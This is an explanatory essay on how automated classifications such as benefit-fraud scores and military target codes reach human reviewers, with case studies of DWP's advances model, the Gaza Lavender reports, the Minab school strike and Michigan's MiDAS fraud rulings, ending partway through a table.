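# How an AI system should flag its own consequential categorizations to a human reviewer

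## What is a consequential categorization, and what does it mean to flag one?

AI systems sort people, places, payments and texts into classes such as likely fraud, military target, urgent patient or banned post. Placing something in a class is a categorization, or classification, and it is consequential when it can lead to serious action for or against someone, such as a stopped payment, a removed post or an air strike. Organisations that use such systems often assign a human reviewer to accept, change or reject the result. To do that job, the reviewer needs a flag, which is a notice of what the system classified, on what evidence and with how much doubt.

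How serious the action must be is a matter of judgment, but draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, offers a workable threshold. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which covers automated decision-making (ADM), treats a decision as significant if it changes someone's legal position or has an effect of similar weight. A bank's freeze on an account over suspected fraud can qualify, but a film recommendation usually does not. The same kind of decision can also seriously affect one person and barely affect another.

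### From a claim form to a refused payment

People who apply for Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for working-age adults on low incomes, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first regular payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model that checks these requests for fraud before paying out. DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the process.

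Suppose a claimant asks for an advance. A model that DWP trained on the outcomes of earlier requests receives her claim data in real time and produces a score, which is the estimated probability that her request is fraudulent. Requests that reach a threshold score count as high risk, and DWP staff review those claimants, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers. Two claimants with nearly identical scores can fall on either side of the threshold, so that only one is labelled "high risk". A DWP employee then looks at the information on that claimant's case and approves or declines the advance.

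Being flagged does a claimant some small harm even when staff approve her request. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same model, reports that flagged claimants whom staff approved typically got their money a day after asking, while claimants whom no fraud control had picked out got it the same day. A refusal does more harm, though the claimant can ask again and her main claim continues separately.

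The name of the class matters too. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records a minister's October 2026 reply to an MP who asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation. The minister said the department uses no such model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. That answer is compatible with the advances model, which sends requests to a payment check. It may also be compatible with the newer model in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), which picks existing claims for review while staff make all the decisions. "Please check this claim" and "this person is a fraud suspect" are different classes, even if both come from the same score, and a reviewer who mistakes the first for the second begins with a wrong assumption.

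The chain can also be circular. A diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) has an arrow from the outcome of the human review back to the algorithm. If an employee wrongly refuses an honest claimant and nobody corrects the refusal, it can go back to the model as another example of fraud.

### Four ways a classification reaches a reviewer

The simplest flag is a label on one case, such as "high risk" on a request. The reviewer then knows that a classification exists and which case it concerns. DWP chooses to withhold even this. Its employees receive the request without a risk rating, mixed in with control-group cases, and are not told that a model sent it. DWP presents this as a guard against human bias, and it does guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. But the employee receives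 only a referral, not a flag in the sense used here. She can judge the claim afresh, but she can't point out that the model picked it for a bad reason, because she doesn't know the reason.

A ranked list orders cases by how strongly they belong to a class. Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch a military example in their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*: analysts receive a list of possible targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. Reviewers have reason to scrutinize the cases on such a list, but nothing prompts them to check the cases that were sorted the same way and fell below the cutoff. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a similar problem in recruitment. Software marks job applicants red, amber or green, and the manager, who was trained to review all the scores, reads the green applications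 but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The software classified the red applicants too, and that classification led to their rejection.

When cases are sorted into a queue, the category a case is given affects how long it waits. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model that predicts from the words of a claimant's message whether someone may be at risk of harm, so that staff can answer urgent messages sooner. The remaining messages wait, though nobody has labelled them "not urgent", and if new urgent messages keep arriving, the wait can have the same effect as a refusal.

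Classifications are hard to see in a written summary. Suppose a caseworker reads that a claimant "gave inconsistent information about her address". The claimant gave two addresses, and someone or something classed this as an inconsistency rather than a house move. If the summary leaves out her new tenancy agreement, that document has been classed as irrelevant. The caseworker sees ordinary prose with no score or label, and so has no particular reason to ask for the original. Language models make such choices whenever they summarise, usually without anyone having asked for a classification.

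*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) measured how much a model's categorizations can change with its set-up. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sorted 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics under eight reasonable set-ups. Accuracy against human coders ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet about a quarter of the questions got different topics under different set-ups. The eight set-ups gave 480 labels to the 60 questions that the human coders had placed under public lands. Of those labels, 440 disagreed with the coders, and most of the 440 were international affairs or government operations. The human coding is itself open to argument, but an official who read only the totals would see less parliamentary concern about public lands than the coders found, and could not tell that questions had gone to other topics.

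### Why most flagged people can be innocent

A reviewer wants to know how likely a flag is to be right, which depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that truly belong to the class.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 claims, 1,000 are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.1%. The system catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
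|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The 9,990 honest people in the flagged column are false positives. Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the class, here 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%.

A vendor could truthfully advertise that 99% of honest claims pass without trouble, and a critic could truthfully reply that 92% of the people the system flags are honest. The vendor divides by all 999,000 honest claimants, while the critic divides by the 10,890 flagged claimants. The reviewer sees only flagged claims, so the critic's figure is the relevant one for her work. The vendor's figure is the chance that an honest claimant will pass, before the system has looked at her claim.

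The general formula makes the dependence plain. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of true cases caught and *f* the share of other cases wrongly flagged, then

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If the base rate rises to 10% and the system stays the same, precision rises to about 91%. So a model can perform well on test data in which fraud is common and then produce mostly false flags in an office where fraud is rare, even if the software has no fault.

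Moving the threshold changes the mix of errors but does not eliminate them. Suppose a stricter threshold catches only 60% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest claims. It produces 600 true flags and 999 false ones, a precision of about 38%, and misses 400 frauds instead of 100. Whoever sets the threshold is trading wrongly flagged claimants against missed fraud, and the reviewer has to work with that choice.

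Real base rates are often uncertain. Schofield, DWP's most senior civil servant, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure the exact share of advance requests that are fraudulent (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Schofield also wrote that staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests after review over three years. That is about 2,300 a year, or less than 0.2% of the yearly total (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). This figure suggests how rare fraudulent requests may be, but it isn't a base rate, because it omits fraud that the model missed and includes any honest claimants whom staff refused by mistake.

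DWP's main performance figure is that it finds fraud about three times as often among the requests its model flags as in a random comparison sample. This ratio is a poor guide to precision, the share of flagged requests that are actually fraudulent. In the worked example, fraud is 83 times as common among flagged claims as among all claims, yet 92% of the flagged claims are honest. DWP also counts a flag as correct when the employee refuses payment, so a wrongful refusal raises the measured precision. Keeping the model's rating from staff helps, because they at least can't simply agree with it.

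The same label can also be more precise for one group than for another. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to get a high-risk rating, but staff confirmed the older group's ratings only 0.58 times as often. The rating was therefore weaker evidence against an older claimant, and a reviewer who saw only "high risk" would not know that.

Scores need the same caution, because a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of cases with that score belong to the class. A threshold also means little without knowing how the system produces its scores. Some systems use deferral, which means leaving a case to a human when the score is too low to settle it. Yorke tried a rule that sent every label with a score below 0.99 to a hypothetical reviewer. Depending on the set-up, the rule sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of the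 labels. In the set-up that sent 0.9%, the model wrote out its reasoning first, and the procedure may have read the score before the final answer appeared. There, 68.7% of the labels that skipped review were correct, compared with 68.5% of all labels, so the rule caught almost none of the errors.

### Facts, definition, action

"The classification is wrong" can mean several things, and an example in the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) helps separate them. An insurer's software reads drivers' social media posts, infers how they drive, classes them as "safe" or "unsafe", converts the class into a risk score and uses the score to set the premium.

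A driver might dispute the facts by saying that the account belongs to someone else with the same name, or that the post about racing home was a joke. Evidence can settle such a dispute. To find the mistake, a reviewer needs to know where the evidence came from and how old it is.

The driver might instead admit to every post but object to the definition, asking why angry language online should make anyone an unsafe driver. More evidence about this driver will not settle that objection, because it concerns what the class ought to contain, and the answer affects everyone in it. One of Yorke's parliamentary questions raises the same kind of problem. An MP asked for support for women facing violence at home and described a refuge close to financial collapse. Five set-ups classified the question as law and crime and three as social welfare, though nobody disagrees about what the MP said. Definitions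 also change large totals. DWP's published estimate of advances fraud for 2021/22 used a wider definition than the National Audit Office had used in 2020, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Finally, the driver might accept the facts and the class but object to the action. Perhaps an "unsafe" driver should get a warning, or a chance to fit a tracking device, before the price goes up. In the benefits case, a doubtful address could justify a phone call but not a refusal.

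Each objection needs a different remedy, often from a different person. A caseworker can correct an address but can seldom redefine "high risk", and someone else may have fixed the available actions years earlier. In its draft guidance on challenges to fully automated decisions, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO asks organisations to give the reviewer the original facts, any new evidence from the person affected and the authority to change the outcome. That works well for disputes about facts, but a dispute about the definition can still remain unresolved because the reviewer has authority only over the single case.

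### Approval without a chance to disagree

Contesting a classification means challenging it with evidence or argument and having a real chance of changing it. A reviewer's signature is not enough to show that this happened. For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects a trained person to consider the relevant data, have the authority to change the result, and step in before the decision takes effect. It expects this for every decision about a person and does not accept spot checks instead.

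Many formal approvals fall short of that. The hiring manager who clicks "reject" on an application marked red has the authority to decide otherwise, but she never looks at the material that might persuade her to. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. Most of the employers it dealt with had believed their tools only supported decisions.

Too little time can have the same effect. At ten minutes a case, the 10,890 flags in the worked example would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a working year for one person. At one minute a case, the reviewer can read the label and perhaps the first line of the file. Agreeing is then quick, but to disagree the reviewer must find evidence that isn't on the screen and defend the choice afterwards.

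The system may also settle the range of choices before the reviewer gets involved. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make this argument about military systems, where a human formally authorises force after software has framed the decision. An analyst who can strike the first target off a list still cannot easily argue for a reading of the evidence that isn't on the list.

A high approval rate therefore proves little on its own, and it should cause alarm when the base rate is low. In the worked example, a reviewer who judged every case correctly would overturn about eleven of every twelve flags. An office that upheld most of them would be penalising thousands of honest people, even though a person had signed off on each case.

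## How are proposed military targets reviewed, and what went wrong in Gaza and Minab?

Armed forces have written procedures for questioning a classification before anyone acts on it. In the US military, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (CJCSI 3370.01B, 2016) requires staff who want to put a building on a target list to record what they think it is, ask several intelligence agencies whether they agree, and get legal advice on attacking it. Some details may have changed in a newer version, dated August 2018 according to the reference list in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), though press accounts from 2026 describe much the same process. NATO's doctrine no longer covers the intelligence check, which NATO leaves to each member country.

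### From nomination to target list

Someone nominates a target, and analysts then build an electronic folder about it. The folder gives the site's location, a code for its function, a description, its importance to the enemy, the expected effect of an attack, civilian concerns nearby and the source reports. The function code is the categorization, because it places the building in a class such as "naval base". Anyone who later checks the folder and finds it still accurate adds a "revalidated" date and keeps the original date, so readers can see how old the work is and when it was last checked.

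After an independent quality check comes vetting, which deals only with the intelligence on whether the place does what the analysts think it does, and for this enemy. Four agencies vote: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which handles satellite imagery) and the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications). Each can concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain. An agency that disagrees must give its reasons, and one that abstains must state that it has nothing to judge by. If an agency doesn't answer in time, staff may not record an abstention. They must record that no vote came and tell the commander, or whoever will approve the target, so that silence isn't mistaken for agreement.

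The instruction includes a sample folder on an invented shipping company that smuggles arms. In it, the imagery agency accepts the overall description but objects that a spot marked "Unidentified Area" on a graphic almost four years old should be marked "Recreation Area", and asks for this to be added to the section on civilian harm. That section still contains a note that nobody raised any such concern. This is probably an oversight in a teaching example, but a real file could also contain a correct objection in one field and its contradiction in another.

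Operations staff and lawyers handle the next step, validation. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and a senior officer decides whether the target is lawful and fits the commander's guidance. Staff do this twice, once to make the target available for planning and again before an attack. The vetting agencies don't assess lawfulness or the commander's guidance, and the lawyers rely on the agencies' description of the target. If analysts have wrongly recorded a school as part of a naval base, a lawyer may give sound legal advice based on that mistake.

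Schools, hospitals and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list. They can lose their protection if an armed force uses them for military purposes, for example as a barracks. A restricted list covers valid military targets that commanders may attack only under certain conditions. Each entry must record who imposed the restriction, why, for how long and who may lift it.

NATO and the United States disagree about how to treat a normally civilian object when its status is in doubt. NATO's text presumes that the object is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that customary international law contains no such presumption and that one might demand more certainty than combat allows. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike that hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab in February 2026, takes the opposite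 view and cites the Pentagon's own Law of War Manual as support for presuming that schools are civilian. A reviewer who can't resolve a flag about whether a building is a school or a barracks must treat it as a school if the presumption applies. Otherwise, she may weigh her doubt against everything else and approve the strike.

Vetting normally takes ten working days, in batches of about 20 targets so that the agencies have time to review them. A command can ask for expedited vetting, with answers within 48 hours or sometimes sooner. It must explain why the case is urgent, and writing "operational necessity" is not enough. Commanders may also skip vetting, though the Joint Chiefs advise against this and warn that it may significantly increase a commander's risk.

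Under the instruction, each command also sets a limit on how old the intelligence behind a target may be. When a target passes that limit, staff notify the officer responsible for validation and take it off the list, and it should be vetted and validated again before it returns. Until it reaches the limit, a target needs fresh vetting only if someone observes a significant change in what the site does, so the old label stays if nobody notices the change. A former senior defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that, in practice, once analysts have entered a building as a possible target, nobody might look at it again until commanders consider striking it.

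Even an analyst who notices a change may not be able to correct the record directly. In the military's central target database, known as MIDB, only a designated organisation can alter a controlled record. Analysts elsewhere who find a mistake have to submit a change request, which the record's owner reviews.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Yuval Abraham's *"Lavender"* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, describes a far quicker review. Israeli intelligence officers told him that the army used an AI system called Lavender to score residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said the system marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. The army had checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found that about 10% were wrong,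 and then allowed officers to adopt the system's output. An officer might spend about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a bombing.

According to the sources, officers used those seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice on the phone suggests that the system is following the wrong person, perhaps because a militant gave his phone to his wife. But the check doesn't catch men whom the system has wrongly marked as militants.

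To find that error, a reviewer would need to see why the man scored highly and consider other explanations. He may share a militant's name, have bought a used phone, or be in regular contact with a cousin who fights. Checking any of these means comparing the underlying messages and location records with other information, which nobody can do in 20 seconds.

If the 10% rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. If those 3,700 were all men, a check for sex would have cleared none of them. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per person would take about 206 hours. Vetting it in the American batches of 20 would take 1,850 sessions. The American procedures don't bind Israel, so this comparison is only a rough measure of how much less an Israeli officer could examine.

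The 10% figure depends on whom the army counted as a militant. One source told Abraham that developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely when they trained the system and had included civil defence workers. The army could therefore have counted a rescue worker in its sample as a correct result, although someone with a narrower definition would call it an error. Giving a reviewer more time with the worker's file would not settle that disagreement.

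The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the software is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Part of this disagreement may be about words, because a database that ranks people works as a classifier if officers act on the ranking. But the two accounts of the review directly contradict each other. The army said analysts must examine each target independently, while Abraham's sources, who were anonymous, described a 20-second check of the target's sex.

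### How a school stayed on a target list

In Minab, the building's classification was wrong because the building had changed. The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood on the same block as a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of it. According to The New York Times (2026), a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images show that the watchtowers were removed, three public entrances and a painted sports field were added, and the school's walls were painted blue and pink.

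An American analyst recorded the changes to the building in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to Los Angeles Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Others reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody updated its entry. When the Defense Intelligence Agency passed its data to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, the school was still coded as a military target. According to Just Security's reconstruction, Central Command officers then drew up the coordinates without checking the code against current imagery.

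*US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting, says senior officials received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. CNN's follow-up by Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites two sources who put the decision to go ahead down to "expediency", as commanders rushed to supply targets for the start of the war.

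On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, Tomahawk missiles hit the school during lessons. Just Security reports that the compound was struck three times and that the second strike hit the prayer room where the principal had moved the children.

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm, compiled names from dozens of sources and counted at least 157 people killed at the school and a pharmacy next door, most of them children. A UN mission also reported 157. Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children and 14 adults. Figures of around 120 in the press cover only the children.

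### A missing flag, a lost note and a bypassed warning

Old imagery alone does not seem to explain the error at Minab. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that planners used imagery that was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least three years after the building had become a school, and should already have shown the fence and the sports field. A newer image would have helped only if somebody had used it to check whether the site was still a base.

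The target record for the school in Minab had a military code and, as far as published accounts show, nothing to suggest that the code was in doubt. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the final check usually works. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, people review the targets again, and if something seems odd they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that in Minab. Albergotti's sources said that a reviewer would have had little reason to doubt the label without an older image beside the new one. The software comparison was therefore available only to someone who already suspected a problem. An automatic check of the label against a map or business directory could have flagged it as doubtful, since the school had been online for years, but there is no report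 that any system made one.

The analyst's note from 2019 is a different failure. The analyst had found the error and written it down, but the note never reached the people who owned the record. Better detection would not have helped, because the note needed a route to those people and some sign of whether they had dealt with it. The Decoder's account suggests that this gap was not isolated, since at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office had already pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

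Commanders received a warning about old intelligence and reportedly overrode it. How much they are to blame depends on what the warning contained. According to published descriptions, it concerned the age of the intelligence behind the target list, and nobody has reported that it mentioned a school. A commander who ignored it accepted that an unknown number of entries might be wrong. That is reckless in a list of places to bomb, but it differs from approving a strike after reading that children were in the building.

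The warning may also have been too common to stand out. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common, though Bryant also called the strike a failure of basic targeting standards, because a first image is only where the work begins. If a large share of the list carried the same alert, it gave commanders no help in deciding which entries to check first. (How to word such a warning, and when people heed one, are matters for later sections.)

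Under the 2016 instruction, a target should come off the list when its intelligence expires, rather than only trigger an alert. But the instruction lets each command choose its own cut-off and adjust its procedures to the pace of operations, and vetting is optional. So the bypass may have broken the rules or may have fallen within them. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed targets before the campaign, but that it is unclear whether it started the formal vetting process. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping formal vetting for strikes on the first day of a war would be unthinkable.

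That official has a point, because expedited procedures exist for targets that appear suddenly or may soon be gone. The building in Minab had stood in the same place for years, and anyone with access to commercial satellite images could look at it. The hurry came from the date of the war and the length of the target list. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military (Human Rights Watch, 2026), and much more is feasible for a fixed site than for a moving truck. According to Just Security, the use of years-old data here is hard to reconcile with that duty.

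According to the same analysis, commanders would be unlikely to face war crimes liability without evidence that someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. It treats the stale data as a system failure, but CNN later reported that commanders had received a warning, though apparently only a general one. The published evidence can't settle whether a general warning is enough for liability.

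Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by 90%, according to Michigan Public (2026). These teams help draw up no-strike lists and check that targets are military. A former official told TribLive that the no-strike list was known to be out of date and that work on updating it had stopped. A Central Command spokesman denied that only one person remained on the task but gave no other number. The cuts left fewer people to check whether a target might be a school, but it is unclear whether they made a difference in Minab.

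### An inquiry that nobody outside can read

Much of this account rests on anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation. A preliminary inquiry found in March that American forces were probably responsible. A general from outside Central Command then led a fuller inquiry and, according to members of Congress, submitted a first version in April. Central Command was still holding it in July. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) described the inquiry as unpublished on 23 October. By then, the US had officially conceded only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

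The secrecy also affects people inside the military. Interviews with those involved could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran, but Central Command let only a handful of officers see them, Cohen's sources said. The Pentagon had also not ordered the in-depth intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official, however, told Cohen that the independent inquiry replaced that review, and that the delay came from having to examine several layers of mistakes going back years. Both accounts may be partly true. Meanwhile, officers working from the same database had no full explanation of how one of its entries came to be so wrong.

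### Did Maven choose the school?

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar and other feeds, and lets staff plan strikes in the same program. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to detect objects in drone footage. In 2026 it also included Claude, Anthropic's language model, which scanned and summarised documents. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons.

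Albergotti's sources told Semafor in March that people were to blame for Minab, because human analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to enter it in the database. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while this was a fixed site from a list that staff had compiled over decades. Albergotti adds that AI would be unlikely to make such an error, because it can take in far more information than human analysts.

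Six months later, Bloomberg reported a larger role for the software. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account, in which officials familiar with the investigation described a chain of failures including outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. EconoTimes also cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

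These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Both start with a record that people had failed to correct, and they differ on what happened to it afterwards. Bloomberg's sources deserve somewhat more weight on that point because they knew the investigation's findings, whereas Semafor's spoke before the full inquiry had reported. Albergotti's remark about AI is plausible for a system that searches the open internet and compares old and new images, but a system that starts from the military code in the database would repeat the mistake. Just Security raises this possibility and warns that such a tool could give an old error "a false aura of analytical confidence".

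Maven may also have contributed through the number of targets it suggested. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day, enough to fill 50 vetting sessions at 20 targets each. Even if every target came from an older list that analysts had once reviewed, a reviewer who had to recheck them all at short notice could give little time to each building.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, and Pentagon officials say that humans make the final decisions when Maven is used in general. But it also matters whether the person who approved the strike had information that could have changed their mind, as it does for the hiring manager who clicks "reject" on an application marked red.

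### What Somalia can and cannot show

To judge whether AI makes targeting better or worse overall, one would want to compare many strikes with and without it, rather than examine a single strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, tries to get closer to an answer by comparing alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after the US military introduced Project Maven's image recognition there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

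| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Strikes also became deadlier on average, with deaths per strike rising by roughly a third, from about 0.39 to 0.52. Faster targeting was one of Maven's aims, so a connection between Maven and the number of strikes is plausible.

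There are other explanations. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump had designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The White House would neither confirm nor deny it. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military used more contractors. The rules changed nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes some strikes under the looser rules, and the comparison can't separate the two causes. The Pentagon also doesn't usually disclose which strikes used AI.

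Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate in Somalia, which counts against officials and companies who promise these benefits. But the figures can't establish that Maven caused the additional deaths either.

Shabibi also describes a 2019 incident in Syria that is more informative about classification than the totals are. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

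Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not establish whether the people inside were a threat. That was a separate and more consequential classification, and Shabibi's account does not mention what evidence supported it. Maven's detections were also often inaccurate at that time. The first models scored below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10%, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Bot Mutiny cites through The Intercept. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the drone footage used to train the models came from there.

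### Maven after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the school strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff have added more open-source information about civilian activity, and Central Command has tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

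For a site like the one in Minab, this could supply the missing flag. Software should be able to detect the inconsistency when a "naval facility" has a painted sports field and a school's web page. How well it works is harder to judge, because the report gives no figures for how many flags turn out to be right or how many wrong labels get through. Even a good detector may produce many false alarms on a long list of mostly correct targets, for the same reason that most flagged benefit claims can be honest.

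Maven still can't correct outdated information in the authoritative databases. A reasonable argument for this restriction is that software that could rewrite target records by itself might also relabel a real school as a barracks, and other users of the record would have no reason to suspect the error. Keeping a person in charge of each record protects against that. But Maven's flags are then in much the same position as the analyst's 2019 note, unless someone sends a change request and the record's owner acts on it. Until that happens, anyone who builds a strike list from the database without Maven gets the old label and no flag.

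The upgrade does even less about warnings that commanders choose to ignore. Maven doesn't remove targets by itself, and Pentagon officials stress that human commanders still decide whether to strike. In a rush like February's, a commander could ignore the new alerts just as commanders reportedly ignored the old ones. The Joint Chiefs' 2016 instruction already had a stronger remedy for stale intelligence, which was to take the target off the list and require anyone who wanted it back to ask the agencies again.

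## What happens when a fraud score is passed on as a finding?

In fraud detection, as in targeting, a machine flags a case, a human reviews it, and action follows. Fraud detection affects far more people, and several agencies have reviewed their past decisions and counted the mistakes. The worst mistakes happened when agencies turned a mismatch between two sets of records into an official finding of fraud before anyone had asked why the records differed.

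### From alert to case

Alerts come from rules, which flag fixed patterns such as five purchases in ten minutes, and from models, which score every case. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a large online retailer that used both. A model scored each order from 0 to 1,000 for the risk of card fraud. The retailer automatically approved orders below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declined those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts reviewed the orders in between, plus some that the retailer's own rules picked out. They checked the addresses, the goods, the location of the buyer's device and the card's history, then approved the order, rejected it or passed it to a senior colleague, who might contact the customer. In a benefits agency, an investigator opens a case and typically asks the claimant for documents.

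The outcome then goes back into the data, but some mistakes are easier to discover than others. If the retailer lets a fraudulent order through, the card's real owner disputes the charge. An honest customer whose order is declined may shop elsewhere, and nobody learns that the decision was wrong. The control-group cases that DWP mixes in with the flagged ones help measure missed fraud because they include requests that its model rated low-risk, but they can't show how often staff wrongly refuse an honest claimant.

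Blocking an order can make sense even without good evidence of fraud. After consulting analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues set the cost of missing a fraud at three times the order's value. They set the cost of blocking an honest customer at 0.8 times the value, since many of these customers pay with another card or come back later. On those figures, blocking an order saves money on average whenever the chance of fraud exceeds about 21% (0.8 divided by 3.8). A sensible retailer will therefore block some orders that are more than three times as likely to be honest as fraudulent, and it would be wrong to record those customers as fraudsters.

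A flag should therefore be worded as a reason to investigate. An investigator who reads "This claimant has left the country" may stop the payments. If she reads "Border records show a flight out on 3 March and no flight back, and nobody has checked payroll records", she can see that the next step is to check payroll records, and she has an idea of what would clear the claimant.

### Michigan's automatic fraud rulings

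Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Its designers meant it to find fraud without human oversight, according to Bridge Michigan. The system compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports, and a difference could lead to a fraud ruling.

Many of these differences arose because people claim unemployment benefit by the week, but the agency often had only a quarterly wage figure, which it averaged over the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a man earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost his job and claimed benefits for the other eight. His pay averages $500 a week, so he appears to have worked throughout and hidden his wages for eight weeks, even though neither he nor his employer reported anything false.

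A federal appeals court's 2019 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* summarises what claimants said happened next. They said MiDAS sent a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information, without explaining what had raised the suspicion. It often went to an online account that people had stopped checking once they found work. If someone didn't answer within ten days, the system ruled that they had committed fraud. They then owed the money back plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take it from their wages and tax refunds. The questionnaire asked about intent, although the uncertainty was about which weeks the person had worked.

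Michigan's auditor also found that the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice in 2014, so many couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld. People with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so that figure alone doesn't give the error rate for all findings.

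The state's own reviews give a better idea. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) has the counts from the first review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers the second, and WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gives the final totals.

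| Review | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| First review, late 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
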